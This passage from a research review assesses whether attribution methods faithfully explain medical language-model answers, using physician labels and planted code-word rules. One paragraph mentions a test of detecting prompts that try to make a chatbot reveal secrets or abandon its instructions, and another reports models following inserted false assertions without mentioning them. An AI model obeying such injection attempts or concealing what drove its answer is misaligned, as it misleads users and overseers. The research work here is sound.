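| One, plus a decoy word | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Leave-one-out loses accuracy when one cue can replace another, as expected from the invented vignette. It still finds well over half of the code words because one code word doesn't fully replace another. Deleting one of two code words can lower the probability slightly, and even a small drop is enough to rank that word above words that have no effect.

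LIME's poor result for three code words is relevant to ContextCite because both methods fit a linear formula to random deletions. When three words are interchangeable, such a fit gives each one only a quarter of the full effect, which noise can hide more easily. But LIME used probabilities and weighted the deletions differently, and Delaunay did not test ContextCite, so ContextCite's performance on these rules is unknown.

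The table covers 22 to 28 evaluations per rule, and another 20 for code words in capitals bring the total to 148. Given how often the four models followed the rules, there should be roughly 530 evaluations, so the published results probably come from a subset. The random ranking found no code words under three of the rules and 40.5% of them under the three-word rule, which suggests too few random draws for a reliable chance level. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 64% and 100%.

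The same cases also show a limit of measuring interactions by deleting a pair of sentences from the full prompt. When either of two cues is enough to support the answer, their interaction is negative. When any one of three is enough, the interaction is zero for every pair, because the third cue still supports the answer after the other two are deleted. On the log-odds scale, pair deletion recovered the full relationship in 89.3% of two-word cases but only 3.6% of three-word cases. The Shapley interaction index, which averages the same calculation over contexts that also lack other words, recovered it in 100% of two-word cases and 89.3% of three-word cases. This limit could matter for long hospital notes, which could easily contain evidence for the same diagnosis in three places.

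A planted rule can show that a method is wrong about a model, because the word that mattered is known. But a method that finds the planted word "velvet" in a routine note may still fail to correctly rank breathlessness, low oxygen and a swollen calf, which each shift the probability by a different amount. The planted effect is also unusually large.

Delaunay's security test used less artificial text. Clef-Flash had to detect attempts to make a chatbot reveal secrets or abandon its instructions, and the labels marked typical command words such as "ignore" and "previous". These words made up 32.8% of the top words for leave-one-out, 22.8% for Kernel SHAP on log-odds and 8.7% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. The methods rank differently here than on the planted rules, but these labels are weaker because an attack can work through unlabelled words, and a model may detect it from those words.

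### Scoring the correct answer instead of the model's answer

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, avoid the mismatch between labels for the correct answer and scores for the model's answer by scoring the correct answer in every case. They divide a patient's history into atomic facts, such as one symptom or one laboratory result. The value of a set of facts S is

v(S) = log p(correct answer | question, S)

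and each fact's score is its Shapley value under v, estimated by adding the facts in many random orders. The team uses the scores to train models that interview patients, rewarding questions that bring out important facts.

Scores of this kind are easier to compare with physicians' labels when the model is wrong. If a model answers "pneumonia" to the vignette about the breathless woman, the scores still show which facts make "pulmonary embolism" more probable. But they don't explain the model's answer, so a clinician who wants to know the reason for "pneumonia" also needs ordinary attribution scores.

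Ding and colleagues object that leave-one-out treats facts in isolation. In appendicitis, for example, a high white blood cell count, tenderness in the lower right abdomen and pain on releasing pressure there matter in combination. They write that omitting one of these findings may change little if the others are absent. This is a good objection during an interview, when the model has only some of the facts. When the case is complete, leave-one-out handles findings that work only in combination, as the rule requiring both code words shows.

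### From words to sentences

Word-level results may not apply to the sentence scores in MedPAIR. Deleting "not" from "Her calf is not swollen" turns the sentence into evidence for a clot, whereas deleting the whole sentence only removes the information. Interchangeable words in one sentence, such as "swollen" and "tender", can also both score zero under leave-one-out, even though deleting the sentence might change the model's output a lot.

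The note about the seizing patient shows how the choice of unit, word or sentence, can affect a comparison. For the yes-or-no question, the paper lists each method's five highest-scoring words with their scores. Adding up those scores by sentence gives the following totals.

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure (planted) | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Blood pressure and skin (planted) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
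| Arrival at the emergency department | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Relative insists she be seen first | 0 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out ranks the two planted sentences highest, so its overlap is 100%. Kernel SHAP ranks the arrival sentence second because it gives the word "emergency" a score of 0.22, so its overlap is 50%. Words outside the top five could change these totals, and scoring whole sentences directly could give a different order. Deleting "seizing" makes the sentence say that the patient "has been continuously for over five minutes", and some of the 0.20 drop may be due to the broken grammar.

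### Citations checked by doctors

In *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), medical doctors judged whether citations supported statements, which is corroborative attribution. The system adds citations from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to medical answers. An automatic judge gives a citation 1 if it fully supports a statement, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues report that this automatic evaluation correlates well with expert judgement.

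One of their experiments shows why this does not validate deletion scores. The model wrote its answer without any documents, and a search system then found papers to cite for each statement. With GPT-4o as the model, 81% of these citations supported their statement at least in part. But the papers could not have influenced an answer that was already written, so they would all score zero as contributions to it.

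A reliable judge of support could still help with labelling, for example by marking which sentences of a long hospital note support a given statement. Diagnoses would be harder to judge than statements of fact.

### Which results can be compared?

The decision-model audit used the same model, methods and measure for human and planted labels, so the results can be roughly compared after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four methods score 0.39 to 0.48 against the words people highlighted and 0.23 to 0.34 against planted findings. People could skip uninformative words, while the planted labels include every word in the sentence, so the higher scores don't show that people's labels are closer to what the model used.

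Leave-one-out came first on both kinds of label, and Kernel SHAP came first when the planted rules allowed one cue to replace another. A study that used only highlighted words or triage notes would probably have recommended leave-one-out and would have missed the cases where it fails.

Llama-70B's 65.9% overlap in MedPAIR cannot be placed on the same scale as these results, because it is based on whole sentences and its chance level is unknown. That figure was obtained with ContextCite, which appears in only one of these other comparisons, the HETA study. The labels in that study came from language models, and its alignment scores are inconsistent with the definition it gives for them.

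## When scores and experts disagree, which of them is wrong?

Suppose a method gives the levothyroxine sentence (S4) the highest score in the vignette, while the physicians label it irrelevant. There are four possible reasons:

- The score misdescribes the model. The model may have ignored S4, and a surrogate fitted to too few masks may have given it weight that belonged to another sentence.
- The model relies on something it shouldn't. Levothyroxine might have appeared by chance in several exam questions about clots that were in the training data.
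- The labels are wrong or incomplete. The physicians may have missed a reason why the drug matters, or their instructions may have told them to disregard it.
- The model reached the right answer by another sound route. This is unlikely for S4 but plausible for the flight (S2). A physician who has noticed the swollen calf may give the flight little weight, while a model might diagnose the embolism from the flight and the low oxygen.

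The attribution method is wrong only if its score misrepresents how the model used the context. An overlap figure like those in MedPAIR doesn't distinguish between the four kinds of mismatch.

Scores can also match the experts' labels when the model did not use the right findings and the method failed to detect this. For example, a method might rank sentences by how similar their meaning is to the diagnosis, without using the model at all. It would probably rank the breathlessness and the calf highly, as physicians do, even if the model had based its answer on the flight alone.

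### The case against human labels

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to measure faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply the correct explanations in advance.

Another argument against labels based on the correct answer is that an attribution method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Such labels reflect what people think the model should do rather than what it did.

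They also reject usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, an explanation system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because they trust the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's decision. The same objection applies to the MedPAIR experiment in which GPT-4o answered from the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest for another model. A gain in accuracy would show that those sentences were useful to GPT-4o, but not that the other model had used them.

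The argument is convincing when the labels are the only evidence. But if other evidence shows that a model used the findings physicians marked, a method that ranks those findings low is probably wrong about the model. Experimenters can also know what influenced a model without judging any explanation, as they did with the planted code words.

The main alternative to human labels is to delete the highest-scoring parts and see whether the decision changes. This test works best if each part contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. The flight and the calf do not contribute independently, so the test is less reliable for them.

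### What labels can test

Labels are better suited to testing the model than the attribution method. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes three uses for highlighted text. A person disputing a decision can object that the model ignored something important. A developer can check whether the model focused on the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. A user who doesn't know the answer can trust the model less if the highlights fall on punctuation. Each use requires people to compare the highlights with their own expectations, and physicians' labels record such expectations systematically.

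This only works if someone has established separately that the scores describe the model. Let f be the share of sentences for which the score correctly shows whether the model used them, and s the share for which the model's use matches the label. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

agreement between scores and labels = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − s)

The agreement is 66% both when f = 0.9 and s = 0.7 and when f = 0.7 and s = 0.9. The agreement figure alone therefore can't distinguish an accurate method applied to a less sound model from the reverse. If separate tests show that f is 0.9, the experimenter can solve for s and learn something about the model. If f is 0.5, the agreement is 50% however the model behaves.

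Agreement means even less when a system has been trained to produce it. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which one component selects words and another makes a prediction from those words alone. In their example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A selector trained to imitate human highlights could base its decision on "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", because that word leads the second component to the same verdict. The highlight would look right to a person even though it left out the word behind the decision.

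In an experiment on news articles with four possible topics, a classifier trained only on the positions of the highlighted words correctly predicted such systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. The highlights evidently carried information that a reader would not expect, though this doesn't prove that the systems used the positions.

### Models respond to material that experts would discount

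In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed non-clinical features of patients' messages and checked whether four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, still gave the same advice. They used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. Their nine edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hesitant language, colourful language, exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in lower case or capitals.

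Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs. After this correction, the rate of changed advice on whether the patient should manage at home rose by 5.4 percentage points for capitals, 6.4 for extra spaces and 12.9 for colourful language. On the same question, changes towards less care rose by 1.0 to 6.5 points.

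MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figures in that range include shifts in advice in either direction. The article also says that, in follow-up work, the same changes to patient messages did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

However, repeated runs are a weak comparison. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), most of the edits had no more effect than a paraphrase. That undermines claims about gender bias more than the claim that wording matters, since an expert would discount a paraphrase too. But if a model is sensitive to almost any edit, faithful scores may be small and erratic for many sentences, and none may stand out. Deleting sentences also can't isolate the effect of capitals, which run through the entire message.

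In a separate test on about 1,300 exam-style cases, seven of the edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. When the models read the full case, swapping the gender and removing the capital letters each lowered it by 7.7 points. Such different edits are unlikely to have exactly the same effect, so part of the loss may come from something else that all the edited versions shared.

The evidence is clearer when the influence comes from a single sentence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence after the answer options of 8,627 medical questions. One version of the sentence was a false clinical claim supporting a particular wrong option, and another was only an assertion that this option was correct. The table shows how often three reasoning models chose the promoted option, which they rarely chose without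 the added sentence.

| Model | False clinical claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 47% on the original questions to 20% with the false claim and 13% with the assertion. Deleting the added sentence restores the original question, so this comparison is in effect a leave-one-out test averaged over thousands of questions. Where the assertion changed the answer, a faithful method should give it a high score, while an expert who knows the answer would call it irrelevant. A physician who couldn't check the false clinical claim might also take it seriously, so that case is less clear.

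The assertion's effect depended heavily on its supposed source. The assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the promoted option by 71 points when attributed to an authority, 53 points with a neutral source and only 4 points when attributed to the patient. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) likewise reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when prompts stated outside opinions assertively.

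Reading the response often wouldn't reveal the influence. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 73% to 93% of the three models' visible responses did not mention the bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 chains of reasoning in which the 14-billion-parameter model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the partial chain to the question without the added sentence, and let the model finish. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the added sentence was a false clinical claim, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

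The reasoning could therefore still lead to the wrong answer after the experimenters removed the sentence that caused it. A method that scores only the final answer, with the reasoning held fixed, might give that sentence a low score and so agree with the experts for the wrong reason.

Whether a faithful score disagrees with experts can also depend on what the experts are asked to label. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions that compare treatments using reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment throughout each question and its reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, which gave 809 altered cases. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for each of the nine models tested. One response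 described a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material.

A faithful score would probably rank the trial results highest. An expert asked which sentences support the model's answer would mark the same ones, so agreement would be high, but an expert asked which sentences a reader should rely on might mark none. Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should always reject such evidence, but this example shows that a score can agree with experts even when the model's behaviour worries them.

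### Keeping only the cases in which the marked evidence mattered

To test a score against expert labels, an experimenter needs cases in which the model demonstrably used what the experts marked. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, assembled such cases from three collections of X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. Models that accept both images and text had to say whether a given finding was present. Each case had to pass three checks:

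1. The model answers correctly.
2. When an image editor removes the finding from the box, the model's answer flips.
3. When the editor alters the image outside the box, the answer stays the same.

This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning, across six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In these cases, something inside the box caused the answer, so a method that attributes the answer to something outside the box is probably wrong about the model.

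The team tested 11 existing attribution methods and its own, MedFocus. It measured each method's overlap with the expert's box as intersection over union, the area the two selections share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives selected results for direct answers.

| Intersection over union (%) | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
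| GradCAM (gradients) | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (covering part of the image) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably finds the evidence. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but it selected at least 99.9% of the expert's box on all three collections. Its precision was almost identical to its intersection over union, so it probably selected nearly the whole image every time. If so, no existing method did better than selecting the whole image on those two collections.

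Intersection over union penalizes occlusion heavily. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area occlusion selected lay inside the expert's box, compared with about 39% for a selection covering nearly the whole image. Its score was low because it selected only 37% of the box. The flipped answer shows only that some part of the box mattered, so a method that found just the decisive part would also score badly.

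MedFocus blanks out one anatomical region, or a preset combination of regions, at a time and selects the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the original response. Its large lead on ImaGenome may partly be because its 11 regions come from ImaGenome's own list, which may make its boxes resemble the experts' boxes. On VinDr-CXR, it beat occlusion by only 1.2 points.

Very few cases passed all the checks. For direct answers, 2.3% passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9% for a medical model built from it. These low rates don't mean the models were usually right for the wrong reasons, since a model that answered "yes" to everything would be right whenever a finding was present, and its answer would never flip. Xiong and colleagues also note that the checks may exclude cases that depend on a global cue, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

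### The same test for prompt sentences

In a written case, the two image edits become two deletions. An experimenter removes all the sentences that experts marked as relevant, then restores them and removes all the others. MedPAIR's spurious rate uses only the second deletion.

| Answer without the marked sentences | Answer without the other sentences | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The model used the marked sentences. A score that ranks the others higher is probably wrong. |
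| Stays the same | Changes | The model used unmarked sentences, through a shortcut, another sound route or a gap in the labels. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Either group is enough, or the model doesn't need the case. |
| Changes | Changes | The model needed sentences from both groups. |

The result depends on how complete the labels are. The case fails the test if physicians mark the breathlessness, the calf and the oxygen reading in the vignette but not the flight, because either group of sentences is enough for the answer. It passes if they also mark the flight, even though the model is the same. Annotators should therefore mark every sentence that could serve as evidence, including those that repeat or could replace another.

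Testing only correct answers prevents mismatches that arise just because the score and the label refer to different diagnoses. Testing explanations of wrong answers would require labels for the answer the model gave.

Experimenters can also investigate disputed sentences individually. If leave-one-out gives S4 a high score, they can delete S4 together with other sentences, or replace it with a line about another harmless drug, and compare the effects with those of paraphrasing it. Deleting S4 alone would only repeat the original measurement. If the probability clearly falls, the model uses S4, and physicians can consider whether it should, but the score was probably wrong if the probability barely moves.

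A single case can't show whether the model uses a finding soundly or as a shortcut. If the model relied on the flight, the experimenter can describe another patient who has also flown but has normal calves, a fever and a cough with green sputum. If the model still answers "pulmonary embolism", it is probably using the flight as a shortcut. If it switches to "pneumonia", its use of the flight in the original case may well have been reasonable.

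Planted cues can test the attribution method on the same model and the same kind of case. The results on misleading assertions suggest a demanding version of this test. The experimenter writes two versions of an assertion, one credited to an authority and the other to the patient, and measures the effect of each by running the prompt with and without it. The two sentences are almost identical but may influence the model very differently. A faithful method's scores should reflect that difference, whereas a method based on similarity in meaning would score both about the same.

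Agreement between experts helps to identify unreliable labels. Suppose three physicians label sentences as relevant or irrelevant, and each independently mislabels 10% of them. The majority label is wrong about 0.1% of the time when all three agree, and 10% of the time when they split two to one. If mismatches between scores and labels are concentrated among the split decisions, noisy labels are a likely cause. If mismatches are just as common where the experts are unanimous, the cause is more likely to be the score, the model or the instructions. For example, the experts may all have followed the same instruction, such as MedPAIR's rule that a finding has low relevance if it only rules out another diagnosis.
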